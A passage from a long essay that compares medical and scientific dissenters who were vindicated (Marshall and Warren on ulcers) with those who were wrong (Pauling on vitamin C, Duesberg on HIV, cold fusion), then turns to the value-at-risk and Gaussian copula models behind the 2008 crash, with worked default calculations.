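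Kimball Atwood, an American doctor who writes about dubious medicine, thinks the story of the dissenters' persecution is largely a myth. He argued in a 2004 essay, *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?*, that doctors changed their minds about as fast as the trials gave them reason to. He returned to the subject in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*. He points out that the acid theory had data behind it, since blocking acid healed ulcers. Doctors could not sensibly have prescribed antibiotics for a germ that nobody had identified, because antibiotics have side effects and different bacteria need different ones. In the same years doctors accepted bacteria as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and toxic shock syndrome, and a virus as the cause of AIDS, so they can't have had a general prejudice against infection as an explanation.

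Atwood also thinks nobody could have made the discovery much earlier. Doctors had no safe way to take tissue from living stomachs until flexible viewing tubes became common in the late 1970s. Bacteriologists also needed methods for growing delicate organisms.

This argument is convincing about growing the bacteria in culture, which nearly failed even in 1982, but less convincing about finding them in tissue. Surgeons had been removing stomachs from ulcer patients for decades, and Freedberg and Barron found the bacteria in such specimens in 1940. Repeating their work in 1955 would have required only silver stain and a hospital with a busy operating theatre. The comparison with Legionnaires' disease and AIDS is also weaker than it looks, because those were newly recognised illnesses for which doctors had no established explanation or treatment to give up.

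Atwood's account is better supported for the years after 1983. Documents from that time show considerable doubt, but less hostility than the memoirs describe. The Australian gastroenterologists' society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting and rejected Marshall's report, so the selectors ranked it among the eight weakest. As Marshall remembers it, the message was that they would be happy if he stayed away. *The Lancet* received the full paper in January 1984. Its editor, Ian Munro, struggled to find reviewers who thought the work important, but he wanted to publish it and did so within five months. An accompanying editorial said that if the hypothesis was right, "this work is very important indeed". The *Medical Journal of Australia* promptly published Marshall's account of infecting himself, and Australian doctors were soon treating ulcers with antibiotics.

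Acceptance took longer in the United States. Marshall moved to the University of Virginia in 1986 and found scepticism everywhere. Lamont thinks Marshall benefited from having started in Perth, because elite professors in Boston would have scorned him.

Whether American doctors were unreasonable depends on which claim they doubted. Peterson's circle had believed that no organism could live in stomach acid, which the culture of 1982 and the silver stains had already disproved. A gastroenterologist who still said so in 1986 was ignoring evidence he could have checked in his own hospital in a week. But doubting that the bacteria caused ulcers was reasonable in 1986, because the self-experiment had produced no ulcer, the bacteria were common in healthy people, and the first large trial was still under way. That doubt became harder to defend after 1988 and indefensible after the two trials of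 1992 and 1993. The American panel met within about a year of the second trial, which fits Atwood's account of the pace.

Ordinary practice fits this account less well. In the mid-1990s most American ulcer patients were still getting acid blockers and no antibiotics. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, exaggerates in writing that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers, since the article appeared only 22 years after the first letters, but the lag was real. It may have come more from habit than from disagreement, since a family doctor with a drug that relieved the pain had little reason to read the trials closely. Marshall himself accepts part of Atwood's case. He told Walker that even today a discovery like his would take about ten years to be accepted, because somebody has to pay for the trials and run them.

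### A dissenter without a bacterium

Atwood is more critical of the experts in describing an earlier dissenter, John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town. Lykoudis decided in 1958 that ulcers came from an infection. By trial and error he developed a pill containing three antibiotics and vitamin A, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and in 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before the field accepted his main claim.

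His biographers think the treatment probably worked. They cite the testimony of grateful patients and the fact that, on present knowledge, such a mixture could kill the bacteria. But he never saw the organism, grew it or convincingly identified it. When regulators asked what it was, he named one known germ after another. He also had no explanation for why every other doctor had missed the infection.

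Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American who promoted an unorthodox cancer treatment. Gonzalez also had devoted patients, political friends and trouble with regulators, and he too said he only wanted a fair test. An official in Athens in 1967 could not have distinguished the two kinds of men by their complaints. In the early twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, so they removed patients' teeth, tonsils and colons.

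In 1967, however, Lykoudis proposed to the minister of health that professors at a state hospital treat 100 ulcer patients, 50 with his pill and 50 in the usual way. He said that if he lost he would become a laughing stock. He wrote that he could understand the authorities' refusal to approve the pill, but not their refusal to test it. The trial would have been small and cheap, and the trials of the 1990s suggest that, if his pill killed the bacteria, groups of that size would have shown a clear difference in relapse. Atwood's defence of the experts justifies their disbelief in Lykoudis, but not their refusal to run the trial.

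### The three tests

Warren and Marshall clearly pass the first test. In two short letters published in 1983, they identified the experts' errors as the beliefs that the stomach was sterile and that bacteria found there were contaminants. This was five years before the first large trial and eleven years before the American panel. They hardly commented on anyone's motives in the letters. Most of their complaints about the profession seem to have come later, and few of these bear on the evidence.

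The errors Warren and Marshall named were real, but they were only part of what had gone wrong. Most doctors in the 1940s had no theory about contaminants because they never thought about bacteria. Their explanation of ulcers had so many factors that an unexplained case did not bother them, and their treatments worked well enough for the time being. No dated statement by Warren or Marshall from the 1980s describes this problem, and no one showed how far the neglect went until historians did a word count. Marshall's guess about cheating in Palmer's laboratory has less evidence for it than the explanation he could have found in Freedberg and Barron's paper.

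An outsider could have checked the first part of their case more easily than anything in Wegener's. In 1984 a hospital manager or a journalist could have asked a pathologist with no stake in the dispute to put silver stain on a few dozen stomach samples. From about that time Marshall also had a simple test, a gel that turned from yellow to red when a sample contained the bacteria, sometimes within minutes. The results would have shown that the textbooks were wrong to call the stomach sterile.

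Staining a few dozen samples in 1984 would have confirmed an error without showing that it mattered. Freedberg and Barron had seen the bacteria and found no evidence that they did harm, which left the question open. To learn whether the error changed the conclusion about ulcers, somebody had to remove the bacteria from one group of patients, leave them in another, and compare the two groups after a year. The reasonable response for an outsider in 1984 was therefore to press for a trial and withhold judgement until the results were in.

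## Dissenters who blamed the experts and were wrong, 1970s to today

In the 1970s Linus Pauling, an American chemist with two Nobel Prizes, began to argue that large doses of vitamin C prolong the lives of people dying of cancer. The Mayo Clinic ran two trials of the treatment, whereas the Greek authorities had refused John Lykoudis a trial of his ulcer pill. Neither Mayo trial showed a benefit, and Pauling said the doctors had run them badly.

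Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and the two chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989 were also accomplished scientists who failed to persuade their fields, and they too could say why they thought the experts were wrong. Semmelweis, Wegener and Marshall were all proved right, so testing whether their explanations were any better requires comparing them with dissenters who were wrong. Duesberg and the chemists make the test harder because most failed dissenters have weaker credentials and worse arguments.

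### Vitamin C by mouth and by vein

In 1974 the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron and Allan Campbell gave 50 patients with advanced cancer 10 grams of vitamin C a day, more than 200 times the recommended intake at the time. The patients usually received it into a vein for ten days and by mouth afterwards. Tumour growth slowed in 11 of them, according to *High-Dose Vitamin C in Advanced-Stage Cancer Patients*. Cameron and Pauling then compared 100 treated terminal patients with 1,000 untreated ones, and reported that the treated patients lived significantly longer.

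The untreated patients came from past records, and everyone involved knew who was getting the vitamin. Doctors who believe in a treatment can easily give it to the patients with slightly better prospects. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* points out that the patients may also have already been short of vitamin C, in which case the treatment might only have corrected a deficiency.

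The Mayo doctors avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning patients to a placebo or 10 grams of oral vitamin C a day. Their first trial, published in 1979, had 123 patients with various advanced cancers, and the vitamin made no significant difference to survival. Pauling objected that most of them had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had damaged the immune defences that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. Few of Cameron's patients had received chemotherapy. The objection was specific enough to test, so for the second trial Charles Moertel's group at the clinic chose 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had not had chemotherapy. In 1985 they reported that the vitamin again did not help.

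Pauling then objected that the patients had stopped taking the vitamin once their tumours grew, whereas Cameron's patients had kept taking it. The two sides accused each other of misconduct and incompetence, according to *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer*.

The Mayo trials did have an important limitation, but Pauling had stressed others. In the mid-1990s Mark Levine's group showed that vitamin C reaches much higher levels in the blood when it is infused than when it is swallowed. In healthy people, 10 grams by mouth raises the plasma level to about 200 micromoles per litre, while the same amount into a vein raises it to a peak of about 5,000, according to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*. Larger infusions reach levels that kill cancer cells in the laboratory, and pills cannot reach those levels. The Mayo patients had only swallowed the vitamin, so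 the trials had not repeated Cameron's treatment. *Intravenous Vitamin C for Cancer Therapy* attributes the conflicting results to this difference.

Cameron's patients also took most of their vitamin C by mouth, after at most about ten days of infusions. The infusions could explain the results only if those ten days changed the course of a terminal illness. A biased comparison with old records accounts for the difference at least as well.

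Levine's finding justified new trials of vitamin C infusions, which researchers have since run. It does not support taking vitamin C by mouth, which Pauling recommended to the public and the Mayo trials had tested directly. The experts were wrong to treat their trials as a test of Cameron's method, and others confirmed the mistake, but Pauling's main claim was still unproven. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* nevertheless presents the episode as a case of prejudice. It adds that some of the placebo patients may also have had high vitamin C levels, which would have hidden an effect.

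### Duesberg and HIV

Duesberg knew his subject better than Pauling knew cancer. He was a Berkeley professor who had discovered the first cancer-related gene in 1970, and an essay in The New York Review of Books calls him a brilliant virologist. In *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987) he argued that retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, are common in healthy animals and people and usually lie dormant in them. He wrote that the retroviruses scientists blamed for leukaemia hardly raised the risk of it. He came to the same view of HIV. "That virus is a pussycat," he said, as quoted in Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026). He blamed AIDS on drug use, and later also on AZT, the first drug used against the virus.

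Duesberg criticized both the virologists' evidence and their motives. He said nobody had satisfied Koch's postulates for HIV, the same rules Marshall was trying to satisfy when he swallowed his culture, and he complained that the theory had produced "no vaccine, no effective drug, no prevention, no cure". Governments had paid virologists for years to look for viruses that cause human cancer, with little success. In Duesberg's account, AIDS gave them a new purpose, and after that their grants, careers and links with drug companies kept them from admitting they were wrong.

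The complaints about evidence could be checked, and new evidence answered them. Laboratory workers caught HIV in accidents, and dental patients caught it during treatment. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* reports that these cases, together with infections in animals, appeared to fulfil Koch's postulates. The laboratory accidents are also a problem for Duesberg's own theory, because they had nothing to do with recreational drugs.

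By the late 1990s doctors were treating patients with combinations of drugs, some of which block an enzyme that HIV needs to multiply. Patients lived much longer. If the virus were harmless, as Duesberg claimed, blocking its enzyme should not have helped them, but he did not change his mind. The ulcer trials had settled the role of *Helicobacter* in the same way, by attacking the germ and seeing whether patients stayed well.

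The accusation about motives lasted longer, since no experiment could refute it. In the 2000s *Harper's Magazine* gave the journalist Celia Farber 15 pages for an article on AIDS and "the Corruption of Medical Science". The drug companies had a clear interest in selling the new drugs, as *Social Studies of Science and denialism* notes, but this does not affect whether the drugs keep people alive.

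Deniers could also say that the profession had united against them. Kalichman (2015), a psychologist who studies AIDS denial, describes in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"* how publishers usually responded with retractions, corrections or editorials when articles denying that HIV causes AIDS appeared in scientific journals. He regards this as repairing a failure of peer review. But Duesberg could still publish on other subjects. Scientific American's *When Pariahs Have Good Ideas* explains why the magazine printed his theory that damaged chromosomes, not individual genes, start cancers, although its editors had no doubt that HIV causes AIDS.

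The denial did the most harm in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki appointed Duesberg to an advisory panel on AIDS. Mbeki's health minister recommended beetroot, lemon juice and garlic as treatment. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS, but the government dismissed it, according to *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker*. Most scientists believe that the policy of 2000 to 2005 caused at least 330,000 deaths, according to the commentary *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. The figure depends on how quickly the government could have supplied antiretroviral drugs if it had tried. Duesberg's share of the blame is also uncertain. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* names promoters of alternative treatments as other influences on Mbeki, and suggests that his supposedly anti-colonial politics may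 have mattered even more.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected inside an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said some of their cells then gave off more energy as heat than the cells received as electricity, and they attributed this to fusion, the joining of atomic nuclei that powers the Sun. Fusion normally requires extremely high temperatures because nuclei repel one another.

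Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. They did not find the neutrons and gamma rays that deuterium fusion should release, and they rarely saw the extra heat, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, Nathan Lewis of the California Institute of Technology set out the weaknesses of the Utah work. Hot spots in the cell could have distorted the temperature readings, the palladium might have stored energy chemically and released it later, and there were too few control experiments.

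In November a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. It advised against a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. Its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won the Nobel Prize in physics, threatened to resign unless the panel added a preamble he had written. In it he conceded that nobody could yet say that all the claims were false, because even the strongest supporters said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed experiment as one of the times when it did not work. The department consulted 18 reviewers in 2004, and a third of them were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place.

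Pons accused *Nature* of "sensationalism of the worst type", and he and Fleischmann wrote that following the herd in editorial opinion was "a manifestation of cultural fascism". Their supporters added that physicists were protecting their own field. Governments had spent heavily on reactors that heat deuterium to millions of degrees, and a benchtop cell that did the same job would have made those reactors pointless. Some of the critics worked at the centre for that reactor research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

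The physicists had a financial motive, but the charge fits the facts poorly. Lewis was a chemist, like Fleischmann and Pons. Several famous physicists were open-minded, including Edward Teller and the Nobel laureates Willis Lamb and Julian Schwinger. Schwinger spent his last years looking for a mechanism for fusion inside a metal. He resigned from the American Physical Society because reviewers for its journal had treated his paper with contempt, so there was more support for the complaint that critics were rude than for the complaint about money.

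The supporters also made criticisms that others could check. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that the famous failures of 1989 were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had published too few details for anyone to copy their work. The two chemists said that 10 to 20% of their electrodes produced extra heat, while the MIT group tested only one. At those rates, a single electrode would show nothing 80 to 90% of the time, and a laboratory would need between 14 and 29 electrodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect even once. The MIT result was therefore weak evidence against the effect. But Fleischmann and Pons were themselves responsible for the missing details, and occasional errors in measuring heat would also produce an unexplained effect in a small share of cells.

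By late 1993 the supporters had a more definite explanation for the failures. American and Japanese groups reported that the heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms, and that above this threshold it nearly always appeared. From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to look again at cold fusion. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019), they reported no evidence of the effect. They also had trouble producing the conditions it was said to require. Curtis Berlinguette, the chemist who led the report, told *Discover* (*What Is Cold Fusion?*) that heavily loaded palladium is too unstable to measure reliably for long. The group thought that scepticism was justified but that the debunking of 1989 had perhaps been premature.

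Berlinguette's group next reported, in *Nature* in August 2025, that using electrochemistry to load palladium with deuterium raised the rate of fusion by an average of 15%. The apparatus was already producing fusion by firing a beam of deuterium ions into the metal, and the loading gave the beam more deuterium to hit. According to Nature Asia, the reactor produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it uses. Ball concludes that the experiment does not show that the Utah claim had any merit.

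Advocates of cold fusion disagree about why experts rejected it. *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) attributes much of the rejection to the belief that the effect was physically impossible. If so, the experts relied on a false background assumption, like the geologists' belief in fixed continents. But *Enhancement Mechanisms of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions*, also sympathetic to the field, mainly blames poor reproducibility and the difficulty of interpreting the results. The second explanation is more convincing. When the US energy research agency ARPA-E considered funding the field in 2021, it noted that after more than 30 years there was still no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand.

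Messinger and colleagues, two of whom work on a project that the agency funded, also accuse the experts of misjudging the risks. They argue that clean, cheap energy would be so valuable that wrongly dismissing cold fusion could do far more harm than wrongly pursuing it, so the 1989 panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against the effect as well as for it. This is a reasonable argument for funding some experiments, which the panel also favoured, but it gives no reason to think that fusion took place in Utah.

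### The same complaints from both sides

The complaints of the failed dissenters look very much like those of the vindicated ones and their admirers.

| Complaint | Dissenters who won | Dissenters who lost |
|---|---|---|
| The experts have money or careers at stake | Marshall's admirers, about the makers of acid drugs | Duesberg, about virologists' grants; cold fusion's supporters, about physicists' reactors |
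| The profession has closed ranks | Semmelweis, about the professors; Marshall, about the "Acid Mafia" | Fleischmann and Pons, about *Nature* and "the herd" |
| An influential study was flawed | Marshall, about the search that missed the bacteria | Pauling, about the Mayo patients' chemotherapy; cold fusion's supporters, about the single electrode |
| A background assumption is false | Wegener, about fixed continents; Warren, about the sterile stomach | Cold fusion's supporters, about what is physically possible |

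Complaints about money and experts protecting one another did not distinguish the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong. The specific flaws and false assumptions they alleged are more informative, but only after somebody has investigated them. Pathologists who used a better stain saw the bacteria that Palmer had missed. Larger and stricter ulcer trials showed the benefit of killing the bacteria at least as clearly as earlier ones had. Pauling's complaint about chemotherapy led to a trial without it, which got the same result. The evidence that Duesberg said was missing was later found, and it contradicted him. The heat from cold fusion was no easier to produce after three decades of better instruments.

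Wegener does not fit this pattern well. In 1930, his longitude figures and proposed forces alone would have made him look like the dissenters who turned out to be wrong. His evidence from rocks and ancient ice was much better, but nobody could make it decisive at the time.

Pauling raised a new objection to each trial. His objections were not necessarily evasive, though they look it, because a trial can have several faults, and the Mayo trials had one that he had not stressed. An outsider can guard against evasion by asking dissenters to say before a trial what result would count against them. Lykoudis came close to specifying such a result when he proposed a trial in 1967.

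In the invented example of the two physicists, I assumed that only 2% of wrong dissenters can show a confirmed error that matters to the conclusion. Pauling's side could eventually show a confirmed error, and cold fusion's supporters had a fair point about the single electrode, though neither correction established the dissenters' claims. Three hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate a rate, but they suggest that able dissenters will often find something really wrong with the experts' work.

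### Citing Semmelweis and Galileo

Dissenters whose evidence has failed to persuade often cite earlier scientists who were wrongly rejected. Duesberg's supporters compared him to Galileo. The American surgeon David Gorski, who believes he coined the phrase "Galileo gambit" about twenty years ago, uses it for the argument that because experts rejected a great scientist who was right, a dissenter they reject now is probably right too. Gorski now thinks "Semmelweis gambit" would be a better name, because the objections to Galileo were mainly religious, while Semmelweis's opponents were his own colleagues.

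A recent example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, whose three authors wanted governments to protect the people most at risk from COVID-19 and let the virus spread among the rest until enough were immune to stop it. Edward Livingston, a professor of surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended them in *The Semmelweis Effect and The Great Barrington Declaration*, published in Sensible Medicine. He called one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, "a modern day Semmelweis" and listed other medical pioneers whom experts had rejected. Leading officials had dismissed the declaration as "ridiculous" and "total nonsense", but Livingston wrote that we now know its authors were correct.

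Gorski replied on Science-Based Medicine that Livingston had left out the declaration's central claim, that mass infection would produce lasting immunity in the population within three to six months. Immunity to coronaviruses fades and new variants evade it, as the Delta and Omicron waves showed. Livingston's case for vindication rested mostly on the harm lockdowns did, which is a separate question. Bhattacharya had also just been nominated to head the US National Institutes of Health, but a presidential nomination does not show that epidemiologists have changed their minds.

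Gorski argues more generally that scientists reject most unorthodox ideas because the ideas are wrong. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at the Wright brothers "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Under Bayes' rule, ridicule is evidence for a dissenter only if experts ridicule dissenters who are right more often than those who are wrong. If they ridicule nine in ten of both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that a dissenter is right do not change. Lewis's crackpots have persecution stories too, so the ratio is probably not much higher than 1. Gorski accepts that scientists sometimes dismiss new evidence by reflex, and that it is hard to tell at the time when reasonable doubt has turned into stubbornness.

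Livingston cited the statistician Ronald Fisher's resistance to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer as a case of experts rejecting a new idea, but Fisher was himself the dissenter, and he was wrong. By the late 1950s, Gorski points out, Fisher was one of the few scientists who still doubted the link, and he was a consultant to the tobacco industry. In a note, Livingston conceded that there are "innumerable examples" of people whose colleagues ostracised them for worthless ideas, but he named only one, compared with seven people whose ideas had succeeded.

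## Financial risk models, 1997 to 2008

Many specialists agreed with the critics of the models that banks used to measure risk before the crash of 2008, whereas cold fusion's supporters never persuaded most physicists that their complaints mattered. Mathematicians described one of the models' main technical flaws in 1999, and some of the people who built the models spoke of them with contempt. Banks, regulators and rating agencies still kept using the models until the losses arrived.

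The consensus in this case lay more in practice than in belief. Large institutions acted as if two tools were good enough to decide how much capital a bank needed and which securities were safe. These were value at risk, which sums up a bank's exposure in a single figure, and the Gaussian copula, which estimates how many borrowers will default at the same time.

### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $1 million, the bank expects to lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. In the usual method, analysts measure how much the prices of the bank's holdings have varied recently and how closely they have moved together, then assume that future changes will follow a bell curve with the same spread.

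Value at risk (VaR) gave managers a single figure for comparing the risks taken by a bond trader and a currency trader. GlobalCapital's *VAR* describes it as the leading candidate for reducing many risks to one number. In January 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that required large companies to report measures of their market risk. From about the end of that year, commercial banks could use their own VaR models to calculate part of the capital that regulators required them to hold.

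Nassim Taleb, an options trader, had attacked VaR in a magazine interview that winter. Philippe Jorion, who had written a well-known book on the method, defended it. Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997) that they agreed on many core points but differed on what to do. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it.

Taleb's main argument was that nobody knew how to measure the probability of rare, large losses, especially in a portfolio of many securities. He listed seven years between 1985 and 1995 in which prices had moved by 7 to 30 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), contradicting the models. On a bell curve, a daily fall of seven standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years. One of his rules for traders was "Never cross a river because it is on average 4 feet deep." He proposed that risk managers describe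 particular crises and state what each would cost, without attaching probabilities.

He also wrote that bank managers feel safe making a mistake if their competitors are making it too, and that VaR would be "the alibi bankers will give shareholders (and the bailing-out taxpayer)" after a disaster. This was a good forecast. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row.

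Some of Taleb's case was too sweeping to test. He suggested that nothing predictable can be truly harmful, because people prepare for what they expect. If so, no critic could warn of a particular disaster. Taleb also did not say which holdings would cause the next one. After 1997, he added a line to his page calling Jorion a "certified charlatan" because of later events, so that line does not count as a prediction.

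Four years later, regulators received a more precise version of the complaint. The Basel Committee, which drafts international banking rules, had proposed new rules, Basel II, that would let banks rely more on their own models. Seven specialists, most of them at the London School of Economics, replied on 31 May 2001 in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They pointed out that a bank's VaR can be $1 million whether its worst possible loss is $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could therefore use options to shift its risk beyond the point that VaR measures and appear safer than it was.

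They also noted that when losses do not follow a bell curve or one of its close relatives, the VaR of two holdings together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a bank can make two unrelated loans of $100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. At the 95% level each loan has a VaR of zero, since its chance of failing is below 5%. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of $100. If the bank instead lends $200 to one of the borrowers, the VaR is zero again, so concentrating the money looks safer by this measure.

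Their most original objection was that risk forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict when people act on them. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further. They gave the example of October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as investors who had made the same bet tried to get out of it. They also thought that regulators were wrong to rely on credit rating agencies, whose grades were inconsistent and whose quality outsiders could not observe. They ended their introduction with the words "Reconsider before it is too late."

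This warning is hard to judge because the crisis of 2007 and 2008 came too early to test it. The seven had predicted that Basel II would make crises worse, and banks selling similar assets at the same time were a large part of this one. But Wood reports in *Basel II backlash* that officials were calling for a review of the rules before banks had fully implemented them. The Basel Committee eventually accepted the seven's criticism of VaR. In 2016 it replaced VaR in its rules on trading risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR.

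### Slicing mortgages

The securities at the centre of the crisis were backed by home loans. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages, divided the claims on their monthly payments into slices called tranches, and sold these to investors. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche absorbed the losses until nothing was left of it, then the next one did, and so on upwards. Investors in the lower tranches earned more interest for taking more risk. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the top tranches AAA, the grade for the safest debts.

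Pooling loans works very well if borrowers default independently of one another. With 1,000 loans that each have a 5% chance of default, the number of defaults will then almost always be between 30 and 70. An investor in the top slice, who loses nothing until 200 loans fail, would be practically certain to get paid. But a recession or a fall in house prices hits many borrowers in the same year, so the safety of the top slice depends on how strongly their defaults are correlated.

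Banks then collected middling slices, typically rated BBB, from many mortgage pools and put them into a new pool called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. They sliced that pool too, and most of it received a triple-A rating.

### The Gaussian copula

The model for judging these pools was older than the famous formula. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace it to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who worked out a version between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that wanted banks to swap loans. The swaps never caught on, but J.P. Morgan used essentially the same framework in a system it released in 1997.

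Both versions covered a single period and ignored when in that period a borrower defaulted. David Li, trained as an actuary and statistician, removed this restriction in a 2000 article. He borrowed from research on married couples, who tend to die closer together than chance would suggest. Actuaries had modelled this "broken heart" effect with a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities, such as those for when each spouse will die, into a joint one. Li treated a company's default like the death of a spouse. His copula was Gaussian, meaning it joined the probabilities the way a many-variable bell curve does.

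The simplest version has one common factor. Give every borrower a score for the year with two ingredients: the state of the market, m, which is the same for everyone, and the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation, written ρ (rho), sets how much the market counts:

score = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cutoff. Call the average chance of default p, and write Φ(x) for the share of the bell curve that lies below x. The cutoff has to be Φ⁻¹(p), the point with a share p of the curve below it. For p = 5% it is −1.645. Once we know the state of the market, only the borrower's own luck is uncertain, and rearranging the equation gives the chance of default in that state:

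chance of default = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·m) / √(1 − ρ))

In a very large pool, this is also the share of loans that default. In the worst market state in 1,000, m is −3.09. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracketed expression is (−1.645 + 0.316 × 3.09) ÷ 0.949, or about −0.70, so 24% of the loans default. The same calculation for other correlations gives these results.

| Correlation (ρ) | Loans defaulting in an average state (m = 0) | Loans defaulting in the worst state in 1,000 |
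|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 52% |

Suppose the pool is worth $100 million, each default loses half the loan, and the top slice bears only losses above $20 million. With a correlation of 0.1, losses in the worst state are $12 million and the top slice loses nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, they are $26 million and the top slice loses $6 million. So the triple-A rating depends on whether the correlation is nearer 0.1 or 0.3.

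Ordinary years give little help in estimating the correlation. In average conditions, the two pools' default rates differ by less than two percentage points, and the pool with the more dangerous correlation looks safer because it has fewer defaults. Analysts could estimate the correlation properly only from bad years, and they had hardly any. Records of subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit, went back only to the 1990s. House prices had risen almost continuously since then, and there had been only one mild recession.

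Data from good years can also make the estimate of the default probability p too low, and this matters just as much. If the true chance of default is 15% instead of 5%, then 48% of the loans default in the worst state even with a correlation of 0.1.

Building CDOs from slices of other pools made the problem much worse. In the same pool, with p at 5% and a correlation of 0.1, the slice that absorbs losses between $5 million and $8 million is wiped out when 16% of the loans default, which has a probability of about 1.3%. A CDO could then be made of such slices from 100 different pools. When Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO software in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind. With 1.3% and 0.3 as inputs, the formula gives a failure rate of about 26% of the slices in the worst state in 1,000, so a top slice protected against the first 30%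 of losses looks extremely safe.

But if all 100 pools depend on one national housing market, they all reach the 16% mark together, and the chance that every slice fails is 1.3%. That is more than ten times the chance that the software's method would give for even serious damage to the top slice. Real pools came from different regions and would not have moved exactly together, so the true risk was somewhere between these two cases. The example shows how misleading a reasonable-looking 0.3 could be at the second stage.

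### No dependence in the extremes

Another weakness of the Gaussian copula is that the worst disasters in the model tend to come one at a time. If two borrowers have a correlation of 0.5 and one has the kind of year that comes once in 20, the other has a 24% chance of an equally bad one. That chance falls to 13% for a year that comes once in 100 and to 5% for one that comes once in 1,000. As the events become more extreme, it approaches a limit that statisticians call the tail dependence, which is zero for any Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1.

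Markets do the opposite in a panic, and other copulas can represent that. With the t copula, a common alternative, the chance levels off at about 25% however bad the year, assuming the same correlation and a typical four degrees of freedom.

Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann, mathematicians in Zürich, showed in a paper circulated in 1999 that pairs of risks can have the same individual behaviour and the same correlation, yet differ greatly in how often both go wrong together. The paper is now online as a book chapter, *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010). A single correlation figure fully describes the relationship between risks only for the bell curve and its close relatives. The mathematicians warned that with a Gaussian copula, sufficiently extreme events look independent, however high the correlation.

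Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann gave risk managers the same warning in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, published in *Risk*, the trade magazine that bank modellers read. The magazine's editors noted that others had already raised the point there. So the profession had an account of the flaw before Li's article appeared in its journal.

Li was also cautious about his own formula. In 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* published a story about it under a headline that The Rumpus' *copula mori* (2009) calls prescient, "How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors". Li told the newspaper that very few people understood the essence of the model, and that the greatest danger was believing everything that came out of it. The warning was sensible, but it would apply to any model. It did not identify what was wrong with the ratings of mortgage securities, and it would not have helped a pension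 fund decide which ones to sell.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 the world's central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper there. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) was about pay and hardly discussed the mathematics of risk.

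Bank managers in the 1950s earned a fixed salary and had no reason to gamble. The fund managers who partly replaced them earned more when they beat their rivals and lost little when they did badly. Rajan argued that this gives fund managers an incentive to take risks that investors cannot see. The easiest risks to hide are those that pay well in most years and occasionally cause a disaster, since the manager looks skilful until the disaster comes. Managers also copy one another, because they are less likely to be sacked for losing money when their rivals lose it too. Low interest rates encourage both habits.

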